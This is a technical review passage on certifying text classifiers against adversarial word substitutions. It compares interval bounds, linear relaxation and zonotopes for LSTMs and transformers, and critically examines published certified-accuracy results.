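IBP bounds every value in the network with two numbers. Linear relaxation instead uses two linear functions of the input and converts them to numbers only at the end. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1, IBP bounds a + (1 − a) between 0 and 2 because it adds the ranges of the two terms separately. Linear relaxation keeps both terms as functions of a, so a cancels and both bounds equal 1.

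In the LSTM example where the gates were a and 1 − a and the memory always equalled 1, the same cancellation keeps the linear bounds at 1 after any number of words. The IBP bounds widen with each word.

A ReLU isn't linear if its input z can be negative or positive, so the verifier encloses it between two lines. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

u(z − l)/(u − l).

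The lower line can be either 0 or z, and verifiers commonly choose z when u is at least as large as |l|. Consider again the function 1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 2, whose true range is 0 to 1:

- ReLU(x) equals x, because x is never negative.
- x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between x − 1 and x/2.
- The whole expression therefore lies between 1 + (x − 1) − x = 0 and 1 + x/2 − x = 1 − x/2, which is at most 1.

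This is the exact range, whereas IBP gave −1 to 2. Linear relaxation isn't always exact, however. The maximum of x and y can be written as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y are both between 0 and 1, linear relaxation gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5. That is tighter than the 2 from IBP but still above the true maximum of 1.

### Working backwards from the output

A verifier can carry the linear functions forwards, layer by layer, or start at the output and substitute backwards until only the input remains. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, compare the options on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers and two inputs, one ranging from −2 to 2 and the other from −1 to 3. The last row of the table comes from solving the example by hand.

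| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
| Linear functions, forwards | −56 | 24.29 |
| Linear functions, backwards | −42 | 24.28 |
| Exact range | −33 | 18.86 |

Working backwards tends to give tighter bounds because it combines the weights of successive layers. Positive and negative weights can then cancel before the sign of each coefficient determines whether the verifier uses an upper or a lower line.

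The lines for each ReLU depend on the limits l and u of its input, so the verifier must compute limits for the hidden values too. Computing them all with backward passes takes a separate pass for each hidden value, which is too slow for large networks. A faster combination uses IBP for the hidden values and a backward pass only for the class scores. Xu and colleagues' software applies these methods automatically to almost any network, much as standard software computes gradients. On image networks, training with the faster combination took roughly three to five times as long as ordinary training.

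### From a linear function to a word list

At the end of the backward pass, the verifier has a lower limit on the margin of the form

b + w₁·φ(x′₁) + … + w_L·φ(x′_L),

where x′ᵢ is the word the attacker puts at position i. It can minimise this expression over the listed words themselves, without a box. With a budget δ, Xu and colleagues do this by dynamic programming. Let g(i, j) be the lowest value of the terms up to position i if the attacker has replaced j words. Then

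g(i, j) = min[ g(i − 1, j) + wᵢ·φ(xᵢ), g(i − 1, j − 1) + min wᵢ·φ(w) ],

where the inner minimum covers the replacements w at position i. The first option keeps the original word and the second replaces it. Adding up the δ largest drops, as for any linear margin, gives the same answer.

This handles a budget in any network, unlike the simplex of Huang and colleagues, which needs an affine first layer. If the first layer processes each word separately, as in a transformer, the simplex also makes each interval δ times as wide as the interval for that word's own substitutions, so it is looser than the box for any budget δ above 1.

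If the bounds on the hidden values come from IBP, they still allow every word to change, and only the final step uses the budget.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents each uncertain value as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms,

c + g₁ε₁ + … + gₖεₖ,

where each ε can be anything from −1 to 1. Different values can share error terms, and this is how a zonotope records correlations. For example, a becomes ½ + ½ε and 1 − a becomes ½ − ½ε, so their sum is again exactly 1. Geometrically, a zonotope is a region with pairs of parallel sides. A box is the special case in which every coordinate has its own error term.

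Affine layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly. An activation function adds a new error term to cover the gap between the function and its linear approximation. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) becomes z/2 + ¼ + ¼ε′. Zonotopes can also preserve some of the correlation between the factors of a product. For a between 0 and 1, multiplying the expressions for a and 1 − a gives ¼ − ¼ε². Since ε² lies between 0 and 1, this gives the product's exact range of 0 to ¼, whereas IBP gives 0 to 1.

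However, the number of error terms grows with every layer, which slows the computation. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to remove some of the terms occasionally. Removing a term soundly means replacing it with something at least as wide, so the bounds loosen.

*Cert-RNN* propagates zonotopes through a recurrent network. In its example text, "amazing movie", the first word may be replaced by "great" or "outstanding" and the second by "film" or "drama", although a drama is only one kind of film. *RNN-Guard* (2023) also uses zonotopes for recurrent networks and bounds the products in their gates between two planes. The resulting bounds can serve as a training loss, as with IBP.

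### Why self-attention is hard

In a transformer, attention lets each position collect information from all the others. Three affine functions turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key is their attention score. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. When words can change, the verifier has to multiply uncertain numbers twice, first queries by keys and then weights by values.

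Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, enclose each product xy between two planes. If x lies between lₓ and uₓ and y between l_y and u_y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) can't be negative, and neither can (x − lₓ)(u_y − y). Multiplying these out gives

l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓu_y.

A formula gives two planes that bound the product and provably leave the least total space around it. POPQORN, an earlier verifier for recurrent networks, searched for such planes by gradient descent. The formula is much faster, which matters because attention contains so many products.

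A plane used alone can give a looser bound than an interval. For x between −1 and 2 and y between 3 and 4, the upper plane for xy is 4x − y + 4, which reaches 9, although xy never exceeds 8. But the plane keeps x and y in the expression, so they can cancel against later terms.

To bound the softmax, the verifier bounds the exponential of each score, adds these bounds, takes the reciprocal of the sum and multiplies it by each exponential. The exponential curves upwards, so a line joining its values at the ends of the score's range lies above it within that range, and a tangent lies below it. The tangent must stay positive over the range, because otherwise the sum in the denominator could reach zero. This rules out the natural choice, the tangent at the midpoint, when a score can vary by more than 2.

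Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If a coordinate can lie above or below the mean, the linear lower bound on its squared deviation is 0. When many coordinates can, the lower bound on the standard deviation is very small, and dividing by it gives a very large upper bound on the output. Shi and colleagues avoid this by removing the division. On a one-layer network for Yelp reviews, removing it changed clean accuracy from 91.7% to 91.5% and raised the average certified radius for one word from about 0.1% to 48% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label. But the certificate is for a modified transformer, and the division would be harder to remove from a pre-trained model that already relies on it.

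Attention also mixes positions, so a backward pass has to track the effect of every position on every other. Shi and colleagues instead carry linear functions forwards through the attention layers and work backwards elsewhere. On networks with hidden layers a quarter of the usual width, this combination took about 25 seconds on one graphics card. A fully backward method took 140 to 181 seconds and proved almost the same radii. Working forwards throughout took about 13 seconds, but on Yelp it reduced the average radius from 0.946 to 0.599.

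### Proofs for balls around words

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues used transformers with one to three layers, four attention heads and a hidden size of 256. Their certificates cover Euclidean balls, not substitution lists, around the vectors of one or two words while the rest of the text stays fixed. The table gives average radii for one word over 10 texts of at most 32 words. The last column gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the label, and the true safe radius can't exceed this distance.

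| Data and layers | IBP | Linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer reduces the IBP radius by a factor of several hundred or more. The radius from linear relaxation shrinks far less, but on Yelp it still falls from about half the distance in the last column to 7% of it with three layers. The last column hardly changes with depth, so most of the decline probably comes from looser bounds rather than more fragile networks. Allowing two words to vary reduces the radii further, to 0.290 for one layer and 0.035 for three on Yelp.

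### Proofs for word lists

Xu and colleagues certified a one-layer transformer and a one-layer bidirectional LSTM, each with a hidden size of 64, against word substitutions on SST. They built the substitution lists in the same way as Jia and colleagues but limited the attacker to six changes. Inputs were at most 32 tokens long. The table lists each certified network with the kind of bound used both to train and to verify it.

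| Network and training | Bounds | Clean accuracy | Certified, δ = 1 | Certified, δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary | IBP | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Transformer, ordinary | Linear | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| Transformer, certified | IBP | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer, certified | IBP and linear | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| LSTM, ordinary | IBP | 84.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| LSTM, ordinary | Linear | 84.9% | 0% | 0% |
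| LSTM, certified | IBP | 79.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LSTM, certified | IBP and linear | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

The second row is the best evidence for linear relaxation. The method certified most test sentences for one substitution on a transformer not trained for certification, where IBP certified almost none. It failed completely on the ordinary LSTM, presumably because an LSTM multiplies uncertain values again at every word, while a one-layer transformer does so only twice.

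After certified training, the difference nearly disappears because the bounds are already nearly tight. The transformer gains 0.8 points, which is more than the variation between training runs, and the LSTM gains 0.4, which is less.

The certified accuracy also barely depends on the budget δ, because Xu and colleagues gradually replaced the linear bounds with pure IBP during training. IBP ignores the budget in these networks, so the models trained against unlimited substitutions in the last epochs. For the same reason, IBP's certified accuracy of 76.6% on the transformer holds even if the attacker changes every word. In a variant that kept the linear bounds throughout, with a training budget of one substitution, certified accuracy fell from 77.0% for δ = 1 to 73.9% for δ = 6.

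Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, used zonotopes to certify robustness both to perturbations within a ball and to substitutions from word lists. Their verifier, DeepT, adds jointly bounded error terms to the usual zonotope, which can then represent a Euclidean ball without first enclosing it in a box. On average, DeepT certified radii 28 times larger than the best earlier method did. It also produced the first certificates for transformers on long sequences in which every word can be replaced by any of its synonyms. Enumerating the variants of the sequences it certified would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

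### Verifiers of 2026

Recent work has mostly tightened the bounds on individual parts of attention. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) replaces the planes of Shi and colleagues with a tighter bound for dot products. Their lower plane can be improved on because the opposite corner of the range gives a second, equally valid one. At each point, the larger of the two is the tighter bound, but the maximum of two planes isn't linear, so a simple linear relaxation can use only one.

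Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute exact bounds on the softmax-weighted sum for given score intervals. Suppose two positions have values 3 and 1, and both attention scores range from 0 to 1. Interval rules allow each weight to be as high as 0.73, which gives an upper bound of 2.92 on the weighted sum. But the weights must sum to 1, so the true maximum is 2.46, reached when the first score is 1 and the second is 0. In general, the extreme occurs when every score is at one end of its interval. After sorting the positions by value, the verifier checks only about as many combinations as there are positions. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can do better from score intervals alone. They tested their method on image classifiers, where it matched or outperformed verifiers that use far more computation.

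*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) argues that the softmax isn't what makes certification hard, because its bounds do not grow with text length or vector dimension. The theory covers a single attention head with fixed weights, so it does not address how errors build up across many layers.

### Subwords and context

Certificates based on word lists assume that each word has one vector and occupies one position. Modern transformers violate this assumption because their tokenizers keep common words whole but split rarer ones into subwords, each with its own vector. If "dull" is one subword and a listed synonym is three, the substitution makes the input two positions longer and shifts every later word. Each position then no longer has a single box, because the positions in the variants don't match.

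If ten words each have a replacement that is one piece longer, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible layouts. A verifier could bound each layout separately, but the number of layouts doubles with every such word. It could also allow only replacements with the same number of pieces, but then the guarantee would exclude legitimate synonyms. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by using a vocabulary of whole words that occurred at least twice in the training data, but a pre-trained model comes with its own tokenizer.

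Some verifiers for small networks can handle changes in length. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) tracks position encodings as words move and certifies one-layer transformers that read text from left to right. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, had earlier certified recurrent networks against user-defined edits.

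Context also breaks the assumption of one vector per word. A transformer looks up a fixed vector for each input token, but after the first attention layer the vector at any position depends on the whole text. In the phrase "a dull film with great actors", the position of "film" has two permitted words and so two input vectors. After one attention layer, it can have up to 48 vectors, one for each variant of the phrase.

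Treating the output of a pre-trained transformer as word vectors and certifying only a small classifier on top doesn't remove the need to bound the transformer's output. The verifier would still need a region that contains every vector the transformer can produce from the permitted substitutions, and finding that region is the original problem. Casadio and colleagues verified sentence classifiers that take their input from such a transformer. Their proofs cover regions around its output but don't show that every permitted rewording stays inside those regions.

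### How large a model a verifier can handle

It is unclear which text classifier is the largest with a deterministic certificate against a synonym list. The one-layer transformer of Xu and colleagues clearly has one, and Bonaert and colleagues extended such proofs to longer texts. The three-layer networks of Shi and colleagues were wider but had certificates only for norm balls. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, a hidden size of 768 and about 110 million parameters. Shi and colleagues left BERT out because their bounds would have been too loose, and its published synonym certificates come from randomized smoothing, which makes them probabilistic.

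Depth remains a problem for newer methods too. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests zonotopes as a way to prove statements about attention patterns, such as which token receives the most weight, in a toy transformer with four layers, vectors of eight numbers and inputs of four tokens. Passing zonotopes through the layers in sequence failed in every test that involved more than one layer. A second method, which approximates the earlier layers by a single linear function around the original input, succeeded. However, it estimates the approximation error from 30 random samples and multiplies the result by 1.5, so it doesn't give a strict proof.

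Text length adds to the computation because attention compares every pair of positions, and the verifier has to bound a dot product and a softmax weight for each pair in every attention head. A 32-word sentence has 1,024 pairs, while an average IMDB review of 234 words has 54,756, about 53 times as many.

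## Certified accuracy compared with accuracy under attack

True robust accuracy must lie between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Jia and colleagues measured both on 1,000 IMDB reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test pairs. Each range in the table runs from certified accuracy to accuracy under the genetic attack.

| Task and network | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
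|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 0.8–9.6% | 3.5–34.6% | 68.9–70.5% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 0.1–7.9% | 0.3–35.2% | 74.2–75.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0–6.9% | 0.0–33.0% | 63.0–64.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 2.3–40.5% | 7.7–68.5% | 72.7–75.0% |
| SNLI, attention | 1.4–40.3% | 1.4–70.8% | 72.4–73.7% |

After certified training, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by at most 2.3 points. For the convolutional network on IMDB, 742 of the 1,000 reviews have a certificate and 750 survive the attack, which leaves the robustness of 8 undecided. With data augmentation, 3 reviews have a certificate and 352 survive the attack, which leaves 349 undecided.

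### What a wide range leaves open

Those 349 reviews may be vulnerable to substitutions that the genetic attack didn't find, or they may be robust, but the interval bounds are too loose to prove it. Jia and colleagues mention both possibilities, and their figures are consistent with both.

A certification method can fail to certify sentences that are robust. IBP certified almost no SST sentences on an ordinarily trained transformer, while linear relaxation certified most of them on the same model. An attack can also miss a substitution that changes the prediction, as HotFlip did when "gives" replaced "provides". When certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are far apart, the midpoint is therefore no better an estimate of the true robust accuracy than either figure.

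Two models can still be compared when their ranges of possible robust accuracy don't overlap. The convolutional network is robust on at least 74.2% of the reviews with certified training and on at most 35.2% with data augmentation, so certified training gives the more robust model whatever the true figures are. The result is closer for the attention network on SNLI, at least 72.4% with certified training against at most 70.8% with data augmentation.

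Data augmentation probably makes a network more robust than ordinary training does, since the same attack succeeds much less often. The table does not prove this, because the two networks' ranges overlap in every row, and a stronger attack might bring both networks' accuracy close to zero. On SNLI, enumeration could probably settle many of the undecided pairs, because the attacker can change only the hypothesis, which is about eight words long.

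After certified training, the attacks that still succeed are mostly on reviews that were already hard for the network to classify. Among successful attacks on the certified convolutional network, using IMDB development reviews, the network had given the correct label more than 70% confidence before the attack in 14% of cases. The figure was 92% after ordinary training and 87% after data augmentation.

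*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* applies the same two-sided approach to the robustness radius, the limit within which a model can resist any perturbation. Attacks give an upper bound on the radius, and a verifier gives a lower bound. The paper adds a search based on dynamic programming to tighten the upper bound.

### How much an attack can miss

An SST sentence with at most three synonym substitutions has few enough variants to check them all, so Huang and colleagues could measure an attack's error directly. The table compares accuracy under HotFlip with the exact accuracy found by checking every variant.

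| Training | Under HotFlip | Enumerated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 69.8% | 1.5 |
| Data augmentation | 72.7% | 71.6% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial | 76.8% | 74.6% | 2.2 |
| Certified | 77.2% | 76.5% | 0.7 |

HotFlip overestimates robustness most for the adversarially trained network, by about 40 of the 1,821 test sentences. That network was trained on texts found by HotFlip, so it may have learned to resist this attack better than it resists substitutions in general. Its accuracy under HotFlip is 0.4 points below the certified network's, but the true difference is 1.9 points.

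These errors are small for synonyms, but when the perturbations are up to three typing errors, the adversarially trained network scores 74.9% under HotFlip and 25.8% by enumeration. The main reason is probably that the largest perturbation space for typing errors is about 280 times the largest for synonyms. HotFlip checks only a few promising candidates, and the network isn't robust on an input if it misclassifies even one of the rest. Similarly, as Huang and colleagues allowed more synonym substitutions, accuracy under HotFlip levelled off while enumeration kept finding new failures.

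The small errors on SST therefore don't show that attacks are reliable on film reviews, which have far too many variants to enumerate. For these reviews, a certificate puts an upper limit on the attack's error as well as the network's. On IMDB, the genetic attack overestimates the certified convolutional network's robust accuracy by at most 0.8 points, but it could overestimate the augmented network's by up to 34.9 points.

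### From a derivative bound to a certificate

The two recent papers that penalize derivative bounds during training describe results under attack as certified. Bouri and Saoud collect their bounds in a growth bound matrix, with one entry Mᵢⱼ for each output i and input coordinate j.

Such a matrix can yield certificates if its outputs are the class scores. Let Dⱼ be the largest distance that any listed substitution can move coordinate j. The score F of the correct label y can then fall by at most the sum of the products MᵧⱼDⱼ, and the score of another label k can rise by at most the sum of the products MₖⱼDⱼ. The text has a certificate if, for every other label k,

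Fᵧ(x) − Fₖ(x) > Σⱼ (Mᵧⱼ + Mₖⱼ)Dⱼ.

Suppose a positive review scores 2.1 for "positive" and 0.6 for "negative", a margin of 1.5. If every entry of the matrix is 0.01 and every Dⱼ is 0.1, each coordinate adds 0.002 to the right-hand side, so a replaceable word with a 300-coordinate vector adds 0.6. Two such words add 1.2, so the review is certified, but three add 1.8 and the test is inconclusive. Long reviews therefore need very small derivative bounds or very large margins to be certified.

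The curvature term that Bouri and colleagues add to the right-hand side only makes this test harder to pass. For example, the function F(x) = x²/2, for x between −2 and 2, has a slope of at most 2 and a second derivative of 1. If x moves from 0 to 0.5, F changes by 0.125. The first-order limit on this change is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the published second-order limit is 1 + 0.125 = 1.125. Using the actual slope at x = 0, which is zero, would give a limit of exactly 0.125. Their proof begins with that slope but then replaces it with the maximum slope.

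However, the sharper limit would not be safe for their convolutional network, which takes the maximum of each feature over all positions in the text. If a substitution changes which position holds the maximum, the slope can jump, and limits on the second derivatives away from the jump don't account for it.

Neither paper carries its bounds through to the class scores. For the convolutional network, the matrix only reaches the features that come out of the maximum. If a single affine layer follows, the calculation could easily be finished by multiplying by the absolute values of that layer's weights. For the LSTM, the matrix covers one step of reading, and Bouri and Saoud compute it only for the last step in each direction. A substitution earlier in the review affects that step through the network's memory, so a certificate would have to combine the bounds from every step.

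Bouri and Saoud show that their penalty reduces sensitivity. The sum of all entries in the matrix fell from 96.50 to 45.33 for the LSTM on IMDB and from about 10,475 to 4,010 for the convolutional network. But certifying a text requires comparing the limits with that text's margin, and neither paper reports how many texts would pass this test.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) does compare certified accuracy with accuracy under attack. It certifies convolutional classifiers against inserting, deleting or replacing single characters. If one edit can change the margin by at most L, a text with margin m keeps its label under any number of edits smaller than m/L, so the verifier needs only one ordinary prediction for each text. On AG News, the paper reports a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

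### Attack results under another name

Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points above IBP. In their results table, 84.3% is the accuracy of their LSTM under the particle swarm attack, exactly 16.7 points above the 67.6% for the IBP-trained LSTM under the same attack. The 90.7% reported by Bouri and colleagues is also accuracy under particle swarm. Both papers define only two measures, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

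The 84.3% is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, but other attacks give lower limits. The same LSTM scored 77.8% under the genetic attack and 76.8% under PWWS, so it classifies at most 76.8% of texts correctly under all three attacks. For S4, a network that updates its memory by linear steps, the penalty gave 49.4% accuracy under PWWS and 42.6% under particle swarm.

The comparison with other defences has problems too. All 80 baseline figures in the 2025 table match, to the decimal, those in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022), so they probably come from that paper. Yang and colleagues always defined a word's synonyms as up to eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5. In their table, the IBP-trained convolutional network scores 75.9% on IMDB under both PWWS and particle swarm, and 76.0% under the genetic attack.

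The 2025 method's scores vary much more, at 76.3%, 76.6% and 84.3%. Bouri and Saoud state the same limits on neighbours but also say each attack has its own source of words. If the attacks used different lists, part of the large lead under particle swarm may come from the words available to the attacker.

Both growth bound papers also leave out the best method in the 2022 table. Yang and colleagues' Fast Triplet Metric Learning pulls the vectors of synonyms together during training and pushes other words away. With a convolutional network on IMDB, it kept 81.1% accuracy under PWWS and 81.4% under the genetic attack, both 4.8 points more than the 2025 method. It trailed that method only under the particle swarm attack, with 81.1%. It gives no certificate either.

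When the word lists differ, accuracy under attack can fall far below certified accuracy. Bouri and Saoud list an accuracy of 9.5% for *SAFER* under TextFooler on IMDB, slightly less than the 10.3% for undefended BERT. Ye, Yin and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 85.36% on IMDB for a model trained with the *SAFER* loss. These figures come from separate experiments, but both could be true of a single model, because TextFooler may use words that the certificate doesn't cover.

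### Which texts count

Bouri and colleagues count only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, so multiplying their scores by clean accuracy gives a share of all test texts. The table shows these corrected estimates in brackets for all their results.

| Data and network | Method | Clean | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 2025 | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
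| IMDB, convolutional | 2026 | 79.4% | 80.3% (63.8%) | 83.0% (65.9%) | 92.3% (73.3%) |
| IMDB, LSTM | 2025 | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 2026 | 88.4% | 86.1% (76.1%) | 85.6% (75.7%) | 92.4% (81.7%) |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 2025 | 72.8% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 67.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 2026 | 63.3% | 88.6% (56.1%) | 89.0% (56.3%) | 90.7% (57.4%) |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 2025 | 73.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
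| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 2026 | 66.4% | 88.0% (58.4%) | 87.5% (58.1%) | 89.8% (59.6%) |

The 2026 method leads in all twelve comparisons as published, but after the correction it trails in all of them, provided that the 2025 scores count every sampled text. They appear to, since Bouri and Saoud describe their sample as 1,000 random test texts and don't mention removing those that the network misclassified.

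If they did remove them, the 2025 scores need the same correction. The 67.3% score on Yahoo! Answers would fall to 49.0%, which would put the 2026 method ahead there. The 2026 method would still trail on IMDB with the convolutional network, where the 2025 scores would be 68.8%, 69.1% and 76.0%.

The 2026 figures are also inconsistent. In the results table, the IMDB networks score 86.1% (LSTM) and 80.3% (convolutional) under PWWS. In their study of training settings, Bouri and colleagues report best scores under the same attack of 82.0% for the LSTM and 86.1% for the convolutional network.

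Counting only correctly classified texts is a reasonable way to measure how often an attack succeeds, and others do it openly. *AdaptDel* (2025), which certifies classifiers by averaging predictions over randomly shortened texts, defines robust accuracy this way in its attack experiments. It also counts a text as robust if the attack hasn't finished after two hours.

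## The accuracy lost to certified training

A network with certified training classifies fewer unmodified texts correctly than an ordinarily trained one, and some of the texts it classifies correctly receive no certificate. The table shows both losses for two networks from Jia and colleagues, on IMDB and SNLI, and one from Huang and colleagues, on SST.

| Task and network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, certified training | Certified |
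|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 89% | 81% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 83% | 79% | 72.7% |
| SST, convolutional | 84.8% | 81.7% | 76.5% (enumerated) |

The rows aren't comparable because the attacker has different substitution sets in each. On IMDB every word may change to one of up to eight neighbours. On SNLI only the hypothesis may change, and on SST at most three words may change, to synonyms from PPDB. The total loss is 8.3 points on SST and 14.8 on IMDB, but the smaller loss on SST may reflect a weaker attacker rather than a better method. The last figure for SST is also enumerated accuracy, which is never lower than certified accuracy.

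Certified training causes only the first step of the loss. The texts lost in the second step are still classified correctly when no words are replaced, and an ordinary network loses far more texts in this step. On IMDB, its accuracy falls from 89% to 7.9% or less when an attacker can replace words. Most of the second step comes from substitutions that actually cause errors, not from failed proofs. The genetic attack alone lowers the certified network's accuracy on IMDB to 75.0%, so loose bounds can account for at most 0.8 of the 6.8 points lost. They can account for at most 2.3 of the 6.3 points lost on SNLI and none of the loss on SST.

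### The weight on the bound

The clean accuracy of 81% on IMDB depends on κ, the weight of the interval bound in the training loss. Jia and colleagues varied κ from 0.01 to 1 and measured clean accuracy and accuracy under the genetic attack on 1,000 development reviews. They could get much higher accuracy under attack by giving up some clean accuracy. Data augmentation with 1 to 64 altered copies of each review raised accuracy under attack somewhat, but never to a high level.

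The published network is also towards the robust end of this range by design, because Jia and colleagues stopped training when certified accuracy on the development reviews was highest. Someone more concerned with unmodified text could choose a smaller κ. Training still accounts for the original texts even at κ = 1, because the bound covers every permitted variant, including the original.

### A network that can't fit its training data

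The certified convolutional network classifies only 86% of its training reviews correctly, which is lower than the ordinary network's accuracy on test reviews. So most of the accuracy loss comes from underfitting rather than overfitting.

Jia and colleagues made the network deeper and wider, but it still underfit. They suggest that the permitted substitutions may act like a large amount of noise, but add that a big enough network should still be able to fit the training set. They think better optimization or tighter bounds might also help.

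Despite the underfitting, the existence theorem of Baader and colleagues suggests that a good fit is possible, because two long reviews with opposite labels almost certainly differ somewhere by words whose boxes don't overlap.

The attacks that still succeed mostly hit reviews on which the network already had low confidence. Certified training may have removed the arbitrary failures and left the reviews that are hard anyway. Another possible explanation is that training on a worst-case loss lowers the network's confidence on all reviews. Jia and colleagues don't report the network's confidence across all reviews, which would help to separate these explanations.

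### Whether the word lists force the loss

Some of the listed replacements change the meaning of a text. Jia and colleagues print attacked reviews in which "badly written" becomes "desperately written" and "incredible" becomes "unthinkable". A network that must give the same label either way has to rely less on words like "badly" and "incredible", which lowers its accuracy on unmodified reviews. Training also uses the longer, unfiltered lists of replacements.

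Adversarial training on the same lists provides the clearest evidence against this as the main explanation. The table gives the clean accuracy of the networks that Huang and colleagues trained with up to three changes on SST and up to two on AG News.

| Training | SST, synonyms | SST, typing errors | AG News, typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 79.8% | 89.5% |
| Data augmentation | 85.4% | 79.8% | 88.4% |
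| Adversarial | 85.0% | 79.0% | 90.5% |
| Certified | 81.7% | 74.2% | 87.6% |

On SST, adversarial training with synonyms raises enumerated accuracy by about 5 points without lowering clean accuracy. Certified training raises enumerated accuracy by another 1.9 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 points. A network can therefore gain a good deal of robustness to substitutions from the PPDB lists without losing clean accuracy. Higher levels of robustness might still require a loss, since the adversarially trained network doesn't reach the certified network's enumerated accuracy of 76.5%.

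The trade-off is much better for typing errors. Compared with adversarial training, certified training lowers clean accuracy on SST by 4.8 points but raises enumerated accuracy by 47 points. On AG News, it lowers clean accuracy by 2.9 points and raises enumerated accuracy by 5.5, to 87.1%, which is half a point below the certified network's clean accuracy. The second step is thus smaller for typing errors than for synonyms, although typing errors allow far more variants. This is probably because a mistyped letter carries no sentiment, so the network loses little by ignoring it, while a near-synonym often carries slightly more or less sentiment than the original word.

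A similar comparison is possible on IMDB, where the search inside the convex hull by Dong and colleagues (ASCC) takes the place of HotFlip. Bouri and Saoud list these clean accuracies among their baselines:

| IMDB network | Ordinary | ASCC | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 89.7% | 84.8% | 81.7% |
| LSTM | 89.1% | 84.3% | 77.6% |

Training against the hull with ASCC lowers both networks' accuracy by about 5 points. Interval training lowers it by a further 3.1 points for the convolutional network and 6.7 for the LSTM (16.4 for the LSTM on Yahoo! Answers). If the word lists alone explained the losses, both networks should lose about the same amount under interval training too. The LSTM's larger loss is consistent with its looser bounds. The lists don't explain all of the 5-point loss either, because ASCC also trains on mixtures of word vectors that no attacker can submit.

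For the convolutional network, interval training loses 3.1 more points of clean accuracy than ASCC. It provides a proof of robustness, but the two methods have almost the same accuracy under the genetic attack. The LSTM loses even more clean accuracy with interval training, and its accuracy under that attack is also about 9 points lower than with ASCC.

Wang and colleagues trained word vectors to keep synonyms close together. With interval training, these vectors gave a certified accuracy of 84.78% on IMDB. Every certified review is also correctly classified, so clean accuracy must have been at least 84.78%, higher than the 81% of Jia and colleagues. This result sets the strongest limit on what the synonym lists can explain, because a convolutional network can correctly classify every variant of about 85% of the reviews despite any label-changing words in the lists.

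That leaves roughly 5 points between this result and ordinary clean accuracy, and the synonym lists may matter more for this gap. About one in thirteen of the answers that Alzantot and colleagues collected from volunteers no longer matched the original label. Some of those answers may be human error, but a classifier can't be expected to keep its label on a review that readers would label differently.

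### Loose bounds as regularization

Interval bounds are tight only on unusual networks, so training on them pushes a network towards an unusual form. Mao and colleagues suggest that this explains the lost accuracy. Their condition for exact bounds fixes the sign of most entries in the combined weight matrix, which leaves the network much less freedom to fit the data. The effect resembles regularization, which penalizes complexity to keep a network simple, but is far stronger than anyone would choose to improve accuracy.

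The evidence comes from images. An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared five training methods on one small convolutional network, allowing each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, to change by up to 2. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the bounds became tighter, from 81.2% after adversarial training to 63.0% after interval training. SABR came between these two in both bound tightness and clean accuracy, which was 75.6%. It propagates only a small box around a damaging input found by search, instead of the whole permitted region.

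SABR also allows a more direct test because the size of its small box is adjustable. Shrinking the box loosened the bounds but raised clean accuracy and, up to a point, certified accuracy. Training on the full box had therefore made the bounds tighter than the proofs needed.

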